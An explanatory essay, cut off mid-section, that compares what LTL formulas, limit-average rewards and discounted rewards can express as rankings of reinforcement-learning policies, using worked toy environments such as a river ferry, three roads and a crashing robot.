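# What temporal logic formulas, limit-average rewards and discounted rewards can distinguish between policies

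## Three ways to state a task, and what it means to tell policies apart

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions in an environment, observes what follows, and shifts towards behaviour that scores better on a given measure. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Before the agent can learn, the designer must state the task precisely enough that, for any two policies, either one is better or they tie. Most practitioners give every step a numerical reward and add the rewards up, weighting later steps less (a discounted sum). A second way is to average the rewards over an endless future, so that every step has equal weight. A third way uses no rewards. The designer writes a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), a small language for statements about time, and each run of the agent makes the formula true or false.

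The three ways of stating a task have different origins. Amir Pnueli proposed LTL in 1977 for verifying computer programs, such as proving that a system answers every request it receives. Long-run averages are common in operations research, where machines, queues and stockrooms run with no fixed end date. Discounted sums are the default in reinforcement learning and in most reward learning, where a system infers the reward from people's judgements because the task is easier to judge than to program. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that many such systems use a reward model that takes a single step as input and returns a single number. One of their examples is the 2017 work in which Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated agent to do backflips. More feedback will not help if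 no reward of this form fits the task people have in mind.

Temporal logic formulas, limit-average rewards and discounted rewards can each produce some ranking of policies that the other two can produce only partly or not at all. A small example shows what "produce a ranking" means here.

### A ferry with two banks

An environment consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a distribution over start states, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. The reward is part of the task, not the environment.

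Draw two circles, W and E, for the west and east banks of a river. A ferry starts at W, and in either state it can wait or cross. Waiting leaves it where it is. Crossing from E always succeeds, but crossing from W works only half the time; otherwise the current carries the boat back. That gives five possible transitions, where a transition is a state, an action and the next state:

- rest west: (W, wait, W)
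- miss: (W, cross, W)
- land: (W, cross, E)
- rest east: (E, wait, E)
- return: (E, cross, W)

If crossing from W always worked, this environment would be deterministic, meaning that it would have a fixed start state and exactly one outcome for each action in each state.

A trajectory is the infinite sequence of states and actions that one run produces. One example is W, cross, W, cross, and then E, wait repeated forever. Written as transitions, this trajectory is miss, land, and then rest east repeated forever.

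A stationary policy sets the probability of each action from the current state alone. For the ferry, it consists of the probability p of crossing when at W and the probability q of crossing when at E, so the stationary policies form a unit square. The discussion below relies mainly on three of its corners. Settle (p = 1, q = 0) crosses and then stays east. Shuttle (p = 1, q = 1) crosses at every step. Idle (p = 0, q = 0) never leaves W.

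A policy with memory can also use what happened earlier in the run. "Wait for two steps, then cross whenever at W" is such a policy, because it takes different actions in the same state at different times. No policy represented by a point in the square can do this reliably.

A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every finite beginning of a run. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) gives this probability as the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each outcome, and these products extend in exactly one way to probabilities for sets of infinite runs. Under Settle, a run begins "miss, land" with probability ½ · ½ = ¼. No single step rules out the run that misses forever, but its probability is zero, because n misses in a row have probability ½ⁿ,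 which approaches zero as n grows.

### Three numbers for one policy

π denotes a policy, E[…] the expected value over its trajectories, and rₜ the reward R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) of the transition at step t. A Markov reward is a reward function R that depends only on the current transition.

The discounted value of π is

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ],

with a discount factor γ below 1. The designer chooses both R and γ.

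The limit-average value is

J(π) = lim (1/N) · E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{N−1} ] as N → ∞.

For an LTL formula φ, the value is the satisfaction probability

J(π) = P(the trajectory of π makes φ true).

Suppose the ferry earns a reward of 1 for each landing and nothing otherwise, that γ = 0.9, and that φ is "the boat lands at least once". Let v be Settle's discounted value from W. The first attempt lands with probability ½, earning 1 and nothing afterwards; otherwise the boat is back at W one step later. So v = ½ + ½ · 0.9v, which gives v = 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. Shuttle returns to W two steps after the start of a successful attempt, so its discounted value u satisfies u = ½(1 + 0.81u) + ½ · 0.9u, which gives about 3.45. Shuttle's limit average is ⅓, because a round trip contains one landing and takes three steps on average, two for attempts and one for the return.

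| Policy | Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | Limit average | Probability of at least one landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 3.45 | ⅓ | 1 |
| Settle | 0.91 | 0 | 1 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The columns give three different rankings. The discounted sum separates all three policies, the limit average ties Settle with Idle, and the formula ties Shuttle with Settle.

These ties depend on the choice of reward and formula. If we change the limit-average reward to 6 for a landing and 1 for each rest on the east bank, the averages become 2, 1 and 0, in the same order as the discounted column. If we change the formula to "the boat lands infinitely often", Shuttle ranks above Settle. A tie shows a limitation of the formalism only if every reward or formula it allows fails to tell the policies apart.

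The limit average always exists under a stationary policy, but it may not exist under a policy with memory. Suppose each rest on the east bank earns a reward of 1, and a policy alternates between the banks, each time staying ten times as long as the whole run so far. The fraction of time spent on the east bank then swings forever between roughly 11/12 and 1/12. Alur and colleagues allow policies with memory, so they replace the limit with the limit inferior (liminf), the lowest level to which the expected average keeps returning, which is 1/12 in this example. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) do the same in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*.

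### Linear temporal logic from the beginning

An LTL formula is built from atomic propositions, which are basic facts that are true or false at a given step. Subramani and colleagues use transitions as the atomic propositions, so the atom "land" is true at a step if the transition at that step is (W, cross, E). Formulas combine atoms using the ordinary connectives not (¬), and (∧), or (∨) and if–then (→), along with four operators that refer to time.

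| Operator | Everyday use | Ferry formula | True of | False of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| next, ○ | "Get off at the next stop" | ○ land | miss, land, then rest east forever | land, then rest east forever |
| always, □ | "Keep this door shut at all times" | □ ¬return | miss, land, then rest east forever | land, return, then rest west forever |
| eventually, ◇ | "I will pay you back some day" | ◇ land | miss, miss, land, then rest east forever | rest west forever |
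| until, U | "Stay on the line until someone answers" | miss U land | miss, miss, land, then rest east forever | rest west, land, then rest east forever |

A formula is true of a trajectory if it holds at step 0. ○φ holds at a step if φ holds at the next step. □φ holds if φ holds at this step and every later one, and ◇φ holds if φ holds at this step or some later one. φ U ψ holds if ψ holds at this step or some later one and φ holds at every step before that. "Until" is stricter in LTL than in ordinary English because the second event has to happen, so the run that misses forever violates "miss U land". A run that lands at once satisfies it, since there are no earlier steps at which "miss" could fail.

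The only temporal operators needed are "next" and "until", because ◇φ is shorthand for "true U φ" and □φ for ¬◇¬φ. The grammar that Alur and colleagues give therefore contains only atoms, "or", "not", "next" and "until".

Much of the language's usefulness comes from nesting operators. □◇ land is true of a trajectory if at every step a landing still lies ahead, which means the boat lands infinitely often. ◇□ rest east is true if the boat rests in the east from some step onward. Shuttle satisfies the first formula with probability 1 and the second with probability 0, and for Settle the probabilities are reversed. The order of the operators matters. ◇□ land would require a landing at every step from some point on, which is impossible because the boat has to return to W before it can land again.

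Authors differ in what they use as atoms. Alur and colleagues label states, so a formula can express being at E but cannot directly express waiting there. Le and colleagues label transitions, which allows tasks such as reaching a state without ever taking a certain action. Subramani and colleagues use the transitions themselves as atoms, which distinguish everything that a Markov reward can distinguish at a single step. This makes the comparison between formulas and rewards fair, because a formula's failure to match a reward cannot be due to atoms that are too coarse.

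### Checking an endless run with finitely many states

Trajectories are infinite, and for some formulas no finite part of a trajectory determines whether the formula holds. Even after a million landings, the boat may never land again, so □◇ land could still turn out false. A finite device can nevertheless judge such a formula.

The device is a deterministic automaton. It has finitely many states, separate from those of the environment, and a fixed start state. It reads the trajectory one transition at a time, and its current state and the transition determine its next state. Whether it accepts the trajectory depends on which of its states it visits infinitely often, because the trajectory has no end at which to decide.

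Le and colleagues use a deterministic Rabin automaton, whose acceptance rule is a list of pairs of sets of automaton states, (A₁, R₁), (A₂, R₂) and so on. The automaton accepts a trajectory if, for at least one pair (Aᵢ, Rᵢ), it visits some state in Aᵢ infinitely often and every state in Rᵢ only finitely often.

An automaton with two states can check ◇□ rest east. It is in state "resting" if the last transition was a rest in the east, and in state "moving" otherwise; it starts in "moving". The single pair has A = {resting} and R = {moving}. Settle visits "moving" a few times and then remains in "resting", so it passes. Shuttle never reaches "resting", so it fails. A policy that always crosses from W and tosses a coin at E visits both states infinitely often with probability 1, so it fails because "moving" is in R. If R is empty and everything else stays the same, the automaton checks □◇ rest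 east, which the coin-tossing policy satisfies.

An LTL formula can still distinguish runs by how they start. An automaton for "miss U land" has one state for when the outcome is undecided and two that it never leaves, one for success and one for failure. A single early transition can send it into the failure state, which then serves as a permanent record of the early event. A Markov reward under a limit average has no such record, which causes the difficulty in "A crash on the first step".

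Every LTL formula has an automaton of this kind. According to a theorem stated in *Temporal Hyperproperties for Population Protocols* (2024), a paper on verifying distributed systems, an algorithm can compute the automaton in time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and the automaton may itself be doubly exponential in size. *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018) gives a direct construction and describes its size as asymptotically optimal, so the double exponential is unavoidable in the worst case if the automaton must be deterministic. Short formulas such as the ones above need only a few states.

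Automata on infinite sequences recognise the ω-regular properties, which include every property LTL can express and some that it cannot. The standard example is requiring a condition to hold at every second step while leaving the steps in between free. LTL cannot express this because, unlike an automaton, it cannot count modulo two.

### What counts as expressing a ranking

A policy ordering ranks all the policies in an environment. Any two policies can be compared, and ties are allowed. For the ferry, the ordering ranks every point in the square, of which the table shows only three corners. A limit-average reward matches a discounted reward's ordering only if it ranks every pair of points the same way.

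Subramani and colleagues build their definition on this. For a formalism X and an environment E, let Ord_X(E) be the set of all orderings of stationary policies that some specification in X produces in E. Then X can express Y if

Ord_X(E) ⊇ Ord_Y(E) for every environment E.

A positive result must cover every environment and every ordering that Y produces there. For a negative result, one environment and one ordering are enough, provided the proof rules out every specification in X. Most of the following sections consist of one small environment and such a proof.

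The definition lets the designer pick the reward or formula after seeing the environment, including its transition probabilities. This makes the definition easier to satisfy, so if a formalism still fails, the failure can't be due to the designer not knowing the environment.

Subramani and colleagues (ICLR 2024) used this definition to compare 17 formalisms. Besides the three considered here, these include multi-objective rewards, rewards with an added term for the policy's own action probabilities, reward machines (which let the reward depend on a finite memory), and several abstract classes that nobody knows how to optimise in general. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, counting each formalism paired with itself, they prove either that the first can express the second or that it cannot. They found no earlier work on the expressivity of limit averages.

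The study covers only finite environments and stationary policies, because common algorithms such as Q-learning produce stationary policies. The negative results still hold when policies with memory are allowed, since two formalisms that differ on stationary policies will still differ on any larger set that includes them. The positive results have to be rechecked for the larger set, and some of them fail.

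Although the purpose of training is to find a good policy, Subramani and colleagues compare whole orderings because training often stops short of the best policy. The agent therefore needs a signal that also ranks mediocre policies correctly. They add that an ordering is the finest unit of comparison they know of. David Abel and colleagues had earlier studied tasks given as a set of acceptable policies. An ordering can be reduced to such a set by choosing a threshold and ignoring the order among the policies on each side of it.

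The best policy alone can reveal little, as a remark in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows. Any deterministic stationary policy is optimal if the reward is +1 whenever the agent takes that policy's action and −1 whenever it does not. On the ferry, choosing Settle as that policy gives it a discounted value of 10, while Shuttle gets about 3.8 and Idle gets −10. Suppose the owner would rather have the boat tied up at W than going back and forth all day. The reward then ranks the right policy first but the wrong one second, and an agent that has only half learned the task may well end up shuttling. Some other reward might get both right, but the best-policy test cannot tell us whether one exists, because that depends on how rewards order the remaining policies.

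However, an ordering includes comparisons between policies that nobody would deploy, so a formalism can fail the test because of a tie that no designer cares about. A failure is more serious if it also affects the choice of the best policy.

The weaker test concerns only that choice. Alur and colleagues define an optimality-preserving translation as a computable procedure that takes the states, actions, start state, labels and a specification φ, and returns a new specification φ′. Whatever the transition probabilities, every policy that is best for φ′ must also be best for φ. The translation may still leave out some of the best policies for φ.

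The translation test is weaker than the ordering test in any single known environment, because matching orderings imply matching best policies. Across all environments, however, neither test implies the other. A translation must use one specification for all transition probabilities, without depending on them, whereas the definition of expressivity allows a different specification for each environment. A formalism could therefore pass the ordering test in every environment and still admit no translation, because no single specification works in all of them. "A slow certain route against a quick gamble" depends on this difference.

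### Expected values of a function on trajectories

Each of the three formulas for J(π) defines the policy's value as the expected value of a function f that assigns a real number to every trajectory.

For LTL, f is 1 on trajectories that make φ true and 0 on the others, so its expected value is the probability of satisfying φ. For discounted rewards, f is the discounted sum of rewards along the trajectory. This sum is always finite, because if rewards have size at most M, it cannot exceed M/(1 − γ).

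For the limit average, f should be the long-run average along a single trajectory. The definition takes the expected value first and then the limit, whereas the expected value of f takes the limit first. Subramani and colleagues justify swapping the two with the dominated convergence theorem, which permits the swap if the averages are bounded and converge. Bounded rewards ensure that the averages are bounded but not that they converge, though Subramani and colleagues infer convergence from boundedness in the published proof. For stationary policies, the averages do converge with probability 1. The run is then a finite Markov chain, which eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and from there the share of time spent on each transition converges.

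Subramani and colleagues list the inclusion among those that carry over to policies with memory, but it fails for such policies when the limit average is defined with liminf. One counterexample starts with the ferry policy that spends ever longer blocks on alternate banks, and a second policy with the blocks the other way round, so that one is east while the other is west. The first policy begins with "cross" and the second with "wait", and each has a limit-average value of 1/12. A third policy tosses a coin for the first action and then continues like whichever policy begins that way. At any time, half of its runs are in the east and half are in the west, so its expected average tends to ½, which ranks it above both the others. But its trajectories are an even mixture of theirs, so under any function f its expected value lies between their values, and no f can rank it above both.

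In the stationary setting, the three formalisms differ only in which functions f they allow. A discounted reward allows weighted sums in which each transition contributes separately and the weights shrink at a fixed rate. The limit average allows only weighted long-run frequencies of transitions. LTL allows only functions with values 0 and 1, where a finite automaton can check the pattern that determines the value. The class of all functions from trajectories to real numbers contains all three of these classes.

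Even that class cannot express some goals, such as making a given trajectory occur with probability at least one half, with no preference for a higher probability. To favour the trajectory at all, f has to give it a higher value than the alternatives, but then the expected value keeps rising as the trajectory's probability goes from 0.5 to 1. Subramani and colleagues show that applying a step function to the expected value does express such a goal.

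People disagree about whether anybody should want to go beyond expected values. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries amount to maximising the expected value of some function of the outcome exactly when they are complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Continuity rules out any outcome being infinitely better than another. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is preferred. Subramani and colleagues apply this to environments with finitely many possible trajectories. They show that if preferences between policies depend only on the lotteries over trajectories, any ordering outside the large class breaks continuity or independence. They concede that one may wonder how much there is to gain from leaving that class.

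The best-known claim in this area, Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis, goes further and singles out rewards. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which the hypothesis holds. As *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarises the result, a Markov reward captures a preference exactly if the preference satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth axiom. The same paper calls the hypothesis a dogma because it implicitly excludes goals that are incomparable or have no common measure. That objection applies equally to limit averages and LTL, since both also reduce a policy to one real number.

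Even with the fifth axiom, Bowling and colleagues, like Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, obtain a reward with a discount factor that may vary from transition to transition, while Subramani and colleagues hold the discount factor γ constant. Formulas and limit averages both order stationary policies by expected value, so their orderings satisfy the classical axioms. If a constant-discount reward cannot reproduce one of these orderings, the cause is either what the reward hypothesis adds to those axioms or the constant discount.

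## Three routes to three outcomes: why a formula cannot rank three deterministic policies

An agent at a fork chooses among three roads, which lead to states called gold, silver and bronze. Each of these states has a single action, which keeps the agent there forever. The environment is deterministic and the agent makes only one choice, so there are three deterministic policies. Any stationary policy is described by the probabilities g, s and b of taking the roads to gold, silver and bronze, which add up to 1.

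Rewards can rank the three roads. Suppose each loop at gold earns 2, each loop at silver 1 and each loop at bronze 0, and the first step earns nothing. The limit averages are 2, 1 and 0, because one unrewarded step has no effect on an infinite average. With γ = 0.9, the gold road earns 2 · (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 18, the silver road 9 and the bronze road 0. A policy that takes the gold road with probability g and the silver road with probability s has a limit average of 2g + s and a discounted value of 9(2g + s), so both rewards order all stationary policies the same way.

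No LTL formula can produce this ordering. Each deterministic policy generates a single trajectory with probability 1. A formula is either true or false of that trajectory, so the policy satisfies it with probability 1 or 0. Since there are three policies and only two possible values, at least two policies must tie.

Subramani and colleagues state this as their Proposition 3.6 and prove it in a smaller environment, with one state, three looping actions and rewards of 1, 0 and −1. If a formula ranks the first action above the second, it must be false of the second action's trajectory. If it also ranks the second above the third, it must be true of that trajectory, which is a contradiction. (The proof is B.30 in their appendix, although their main text points to B.24, a theorem about multi-objective rewards.) Deterministic policies with memory can generate every infinite sequence of the three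 actions, but a formula still sorts these sequences into only two classes.

### Counting the missing rankings

There are 13 ways to rank three outcomes if ties are allowed: 6 strict rankings, 3 with one outcome above a tied pair, 3 with a tied pair above one outcome, and 1 in which everything ties. A formula ranks the outcomes by dividing them into successes and failures. There are 2³ = 8 such divisions, but "all succeed" and "all fail" both produce the complete tie, which leaves the 7 rankings that contain a tie and none of the 6 strict ones. Formulas such as ◇ gold and ◇ (gold ∨ silver) produce all 7, where each outcome's name stands for the loop at that outcome.

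| Outcomes | Rankings with ties | Rankings a formula can produce |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 13 | 7 |
| 4 | 75 | 15 |
| 5 | 541 | 31 |

For n outcomes, formulas can produce 2ⁿ − 1 rankings, and their share of all possible rankings shrinks quickly as n grows. With four outcomes, formulas can produce 15 of the 75 possible rankings. The other 60 are the 24 strict rankings and the 36 with three levels. With ten outcomes, formulas can produce 1,023 of more than 102 million.

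The first row of the table shows no loss, and this holds for any two trajectories that differ. Suppose they first differ at step k, where one makes transition t and the other does not. The formula made of k "next" operators followed by t is true of the first trajectory and false of the second. A designer can combine such formulas with "and" and "or" to make any chosen subset of a finite set of trajectories succeed and the rest fail. An LTL formula can therefore separate any two trajectories, but it has only two grades, success and failure, so it cannot give three trajectories three different grades.

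### Where chance breaks the proof

The argument holds only if the environment is deterministic as well as the policies. In a stochastic environment, a deterministic policy can satisfy a formula with a probability anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the three roads lead to the same goal with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and otherwise to a dead end. Then the formula "eventually goal" strictly ranks the three policies.

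A random start state is enough to break the proof, even if every action has a certain outcome. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent starts at a fork called heads or a fork called tails, and the same three roads lead from each fork to the same three outcomes. Consider the formula

◇ gold ∨ (heads ∧ ◇ silver),

where "heads" is true if the run starts at the heads fork. Always taking the gold road satisfies it with probability 1, always taking the silver road with probability ½, and always taking the bronze road with probability 0. The coin has nothing to do with the task, but the formula uses it to make silver half a success.

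The original environment has no coin, so the only randomness is the agent's own. If a formula is true of gold and false of bronze, a policy that takes the gold road with probability g and the bronze road otherwise has a value of g. These mixtures can therefore have any value from 0 to 1. But a policy that always takes the silver road still has a value of either 0 or 1, so it ties with gold or bronze and no formula can rank it strictly between them.

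Rewards of 2 for gold, 1 for silver and 0 for bronze make certain silver as good as an even chance of gold or bronze. A formula that counts silver as a success ranks certain silver above a 99.9% chance of gold with bronze otherwise. If the formula counts silver as a failure, it ranks certain silver below even a 0.1% chance of gold with bronze otherwise.

When each of the three roads has a certain outcome, this loss doesn't affect the choice of the best policy, since ◇ gold still ranks the gold road first. It matters to an agent that has not found the gold road, because ◇ gold gives it no reason to prefer silver to bronze. When outcomes are uncertain, the loss can also change which policy is best. Suppose one road leads to silver for certain and another leads to gold with probability p and to bronze otherwise. An owner who values silver halfway between the other two wants the agent to gamble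 exactly when p is above ½. Under ◇ (gold ∨ silver) the agent should take the silver road for every p below 1, while under ◇ gold it should gamble for every p above 0. A designer who knows p can pick the formula that gives the right answer, but no single formula does so at both p = 0.4 and p = 0.6, because silver would have to count as a success at 0.4 and as a failure at 0.6.

### Adding up several formulas

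The simplest repair is to use two formulas and add their satisfaction probabilities:

P(◇ gold) + P(◇ (gold ∨ silver)) = g + (g + s) = 2g + s.

The probabilities of satisfying the two formulas add up to 2, 1 and 0 for the three routes. This sum equals the limit average for every stationary policy, so it ranks these policies in the same order. Half of the sum is the probability of success if a fair coin decides which of the two formulas the run must satisfy. The randomness that came from the start state is now part of the specification instead of the environment.

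The same method works for any finite set of trajectories with scores v₁ < v₂ < … < v_k. The designer writes one formula for "the score is at least v₂", another for "the score is at least v₃" and so on, and weights each by the gap between its score and the one below. In any deterministic environment, weighted formulas can therefore produce every ranking of the deterministic stationary policies that gives policies with the same trajectory the same rank. Two policies that differ only in states they never visit must tie, because whether a formula is true depends only on the trajectory.

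This repair requires the designer to choose numerical weights. With weight a on ◇ gold and weight c on ◇ (gold ∨ silver), gold scores a + c, silver c and bronze 0. Any positive weights rank the three roads correctly, but they also make certain silver worth exactly as much as a gamble that gives gold with probability c/(a + c) and bronze otherwise. A designer who chose logic to avoid such judgements still has to make them. A finite weighted sum of formulas also takes only finitely many values on trajectories, so it cannot match a reward that varies continuously with long-run frequencies, which is the subject of "Running a machine for a share of the time".

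Recent work in reinforcement learning uses weighted formulas of this sort, usually in LTLf, a version of LTL for runs that end. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) specifies a task as a set of formulas, each with a weight. For CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, it gives weight 2 to eventually staying at a goal position and weight 4 to always keeping the pole balanced. An automaton tracks each formula and, in the paper's Boolean version, emits the formula's weight at every step it is in an accepting state. A run that satisfies a formula early therefore collects the weight more often than one that satisfies it late, so the total is not quite the weighted sum of satisfaction probabilities.

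Adalat and Belardinelli also let a violated safety formula override the other formulas. After the violation, the reward at every step is a fixed number, either zero or negative. The total still includes rewards from before the violation, so a large enough early gain can outweigh it. "Visiting a petrol station exactly once" describes a stricter priority, in which an average reward only breaks ties between policies that satisfy a formula equally well.

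Giving reward only at the end of an episode avoids the dependence on timing. In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an automaton again tracks each formula, but the reward is a vector, given at the last step, that records which formulas the run satisfied. Each entry's expected value is therefore the probability of satisfying that formula. Each formula belongs to a different agent, so the entries don't need a common scale. For a single agent, a weighted sum of the entries would give the repair above.

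People may find it easier to compare goals than to choose weights. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) uses such comparisons as its data. It cites a 2023 planning method by Hazhar Rahmani, Abhishek Kulkarni and Jie Fu for partially ordered preferences. With a partial order, the designer doesn't have to compare every pair of goals, but some pairs of policies may then have no ranking, not even a tie.

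### Formulas with degrees of truth

Another fix is to keep a single formula but let it take any value between 0 and 1. Shaull Almagor, Udi Boker and Orna Kupferman developed this idea in a 2013 paper on formalising and reasoning about quality. In their logic, LTL[F], atoms are still either true or false. "Or" takes the larger of two values, "and" takes the smaller, and "not" subtracts the value from 1. The designer can add other functions, such as factoring, which multiplies a formula's value by a constant λ, or a weighted average of two formulas' values.

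With factoring written as ∇, the formula

◇ gold ∨ ∇½ ◇ silver

has the value 1 on the gold road, ½ on the silver road and 0 on the bronze road. Its expected value under a stationary policy is g + ½s, which again produces the whole ordering.

*High-Quality Synthesis Against Stochastic Environments* (Almagor and Kupferman, 2016) studies how to maximise such expected values. In one example, a controller must close the connection to a hard drive as soon as possible, but with probability p more data arrives in the second cycle, and closing in the first cycle would lose it. Closing early scores 0 if data arrives and 1 if not, an expected value of 1 − p. Closing late scores 1 if data arrives and ½, the silver outcome, if the wait was needless, an expected value of ½(1 + p). Closing late is therefore better when p is above ⅓. An ordinary formula cannot give this threshold, because it must count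 the needless wait either as a success, which favours closing late for every positive p, or as a failure, which moves the threshold to ½.

A controller that maximises its expected grade may sometimes fail completely. For p below ⅓, the better controller closes early and scores 0 whenever data arrives. Almagor and Kupferman therefore also solve a version in which the system must reach a minimum value with probability 1 and maximises the expected value subject to that. A minimum of ½ would force the controller to close late for any p above 0.

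Graded formulas have the same power as weighted sets of ordinary ones. A graded formula φ takes at most 2^|φ| different values, where |φ| is its length. For any value v, an ordinary formula can state that φ reaches at least v. For instance, "until" uses only maximum and minimum, so φ U ψ reaches v exactly when φ reaches v at every step until ψ does. For an added function such as the average, the designer lists the finitely many combinations of values that give a result of at least v and joins them with "or". Weighting these formulas by the gaps between successive values gives the expected value of φ. Conversely, repeated averages can build any weighted sum, up to a rescaling that doesn't change the ranking.

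Almagor and Kupferman show that constructing a system with the highest expected value is 2EXPTIME-complete, meaning it needs doubly exponential time in general. Ordinary LTL has the same complexity, so the grades do not make the problem harder in the worst case. But a graded formula has only finitely many values, so it cannot rank reaching gold at step 5 above reaching it at step 6, step 6 above step 7, and so on forever. *Discounting in LTL* (2014) adds temporal operators whose value shrinks with the wait, which allows infinitely many values. *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting* (2014) combines these operators with functions such as the average and, as its title indicates, aims for a near-optimal schedule.

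A designer can also obtain grades without choosing numbers. *Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (2015) uses five ordered truth values, which depend on whether a condition never holds, or holds at least once, infinitely often, from some step onward, or always. Let the condition be true on the road to gold and in the loops at gold and silver, and false on every other transition. It then always holds on the gold run, holds from the second step onward on the silver run, and never holds on the bronze run, so the three runs receive different truth values. These values can't be averaged, so they rank the three certain roads but don't determine whether certain silver is better than an even chance of gold or bronze.

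### Margins of satisfaction

In the graded logics above, the atoms are true or false and the operators introduce the numbers. Atoms can also take numeric values, as in the quantitative version of Adalat and Belardinelli's method, where the atom "balanced" equals 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 as the pole tilts to 0.209 radians. They use these values to give the agent more frequent feedback during training, rather than to express more rankings.

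Using graded rather than Boolean formulas has a large effect on training in some tasks. In Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-link pendulum, average task completion during training was 94.8% with graded formulas, 4.8% with Boolean ones and 99.1% with the reward supplied with the task. Adalat and Belardinelli conclude that graded formulas consistently match or outperform Boolean ones, but their table shows an exception in Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes to avoid, where the Boolean version reached 62.2% and the graded version 59.0%. They explain that distance measures can mislead in grid worlds because such measures ignore obstacles.

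Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the same idea to real-valued measurements such as a robot's position. Its atoms are inequalities, and a quantity called robustness measures the margin by which a run satisfies or violates a formula. For an atom h ≥ 0, the robustness is h itself. "And" and "always" take the minimum, "or" and "eventually" take the maximum, and "not" reverses the sign. Subramani and colleagues leave STL out of their comparison because it is equivalent to LTL when states and time are discrete. The equivalence holds for truth and falsity but not for robustness. If a signal m equals 2 at gold, 1 at silver and 0 elsewhere, then the robustness of "eventually m ≥ ½" strictly ranks the three roads, with values of 1.5 for gold, 0.5 for silver and −0.5 for bronze.

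The signal m is effectively a reward, though, and the designer still has to supply it. Robustness also depends on a single critical moment, so a run that reaches gold once scores as high as one that stays there. Finally, a policy with higher expected robustness can be less likely to satisfy the formula. Certain silver has a robustness of 0.5 and always satisfies the formula. A gamble with a 60% chance of gold and a 40% chance of bronze has a higher expected robustness, 0.6 · 1.5 − 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.7, but fails the formula 40% of the time.

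Weighted STL multiplies the parts of a formula by positive weights, which a program can fit to people's preferences. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) applies it to robotics and Formula 1. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) examines which strict rankings of a given set of signals the weights can produce. The weights cannot change the sign of a signal's robustness, so every satisfying signal ranks above every violating one, and all signals with zero robustness tie.

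Even among signals that satisfy the formula, some rankings may be impossible under any choice of weights. Karagulle and colleagues give an example with the formula (x ≥ 0) ∧ (y ≥ 0), whose robustness is min(w₁x, w₂y), and four signals with (x, y) equal to (8, ⅛), (2, ½), (½, 2) and (⅛, 8). They list 7 of the 24 rankings as achievable, but the correct number is 6. Two rankings on their list, 3-2-1-4 and 2-3-4-1 (highest first), are impossible. The third signal ranks above the second only if w₁ is greater than w₂, and the first ranks above the fourth only if w₁ is less than w₂. The ranking 3-2-1-4 requires both conditions at once, and 2-3-4-1 requires the reverse of both. The list also omits 3-2-4-1, which is achievable.

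The error does not affect the main point. If φ is the formula above, φ ∨ φ has the same meaning, but its two copies of φ can carry different weights, and it can produce all 24 rankings. φ ∧ φ has just as many weights as φ ∨ φ but produces no more rankings than φ. In ordinary LTL, formulas that are true of the same trajectories always rank policies the same way, but simplifying a weighted STL formula without changing its meaning may remove most of the rankings it could produce.

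## A crash on the first step: why limit averages ignore early differences

A delivery robot starts at a gate and can drive to the dock carefully or recklessly. Either way it arrives after one step and stays at the dock forever, but driving recklessly causes a crash that costs 1,000. The environment is deterministic and has three transitions:

- arrive: (gate, careful, dock), reward 0
- crash: (gate, reckless, dock), reward −1,000
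- rest: (dock, stay, dock), reward 0

After N steps, the reckless policy has an average reward of −1,000/N. This is −10 after 100 steps, −0.1 after 10,000 and 0 in the limit. The careful policy's average is always 0, so the two policies have the same limit average.

Changing the rewards does not help. For any reward function R, the careful policy's average over N steps is

(R(arrive) + (N − 1) · R(rest)) / N,

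and the reckless policy's average has R(crash) in place of R(arrive). Both approach R(rest) as N grows. A penalty of a billion takes longer to fade than a penalty of 1,000, but it still fades.

Discounted rewards separate the policies. The crash happens at step 0, where the weight γ⁰ is 1, so the careful policy is ahead by 1,000 whatever γ is. The formula □ ¬crash also separates them, since only the careful run satisfies it.

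Subramani and colleagues prove this in Proposition 3.7, using an environment where two routes of two steps each lead to the same absorbing state (a state that the agent never leaves). They distinguish the routes with a reward of 1 for the first step of the upper route, or with a formula that requires the agent to pass through that route's middle state. Under a limit average, both routes have the same value, which is the reward for each step spent in the absorbing state.

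A stationary policy for the robot is defined by the probability c that it drives recklessly. Discounted rewards and LTL formulas can each produce three orderings of these policies: lower c is better, higher c is better, or all policies tie. Limit averages can produce only the tie.

This failure affects which policies are optimal, unlike a formula's failure to rank three certain roads. Here, every policy, including the one that always crashes, is optimal under every limit-average reward. So no optimality-preserving translation can turn "never crash" into a limit-average Markov reward.

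### Long-run frequencies

The general reason is that a limit average depends only on how often each transition occurs in the long run. For a stationary policy π and a transition t, let

d(t) = lim (1/N) · [P(step 0 is t) + … + P(step N−1 is t)] as N → ∞.

There are finitely many transitions, so we can group the expected rewards by transition before taking the limit:

J(π) = sum over all t of R(t) · d(t).

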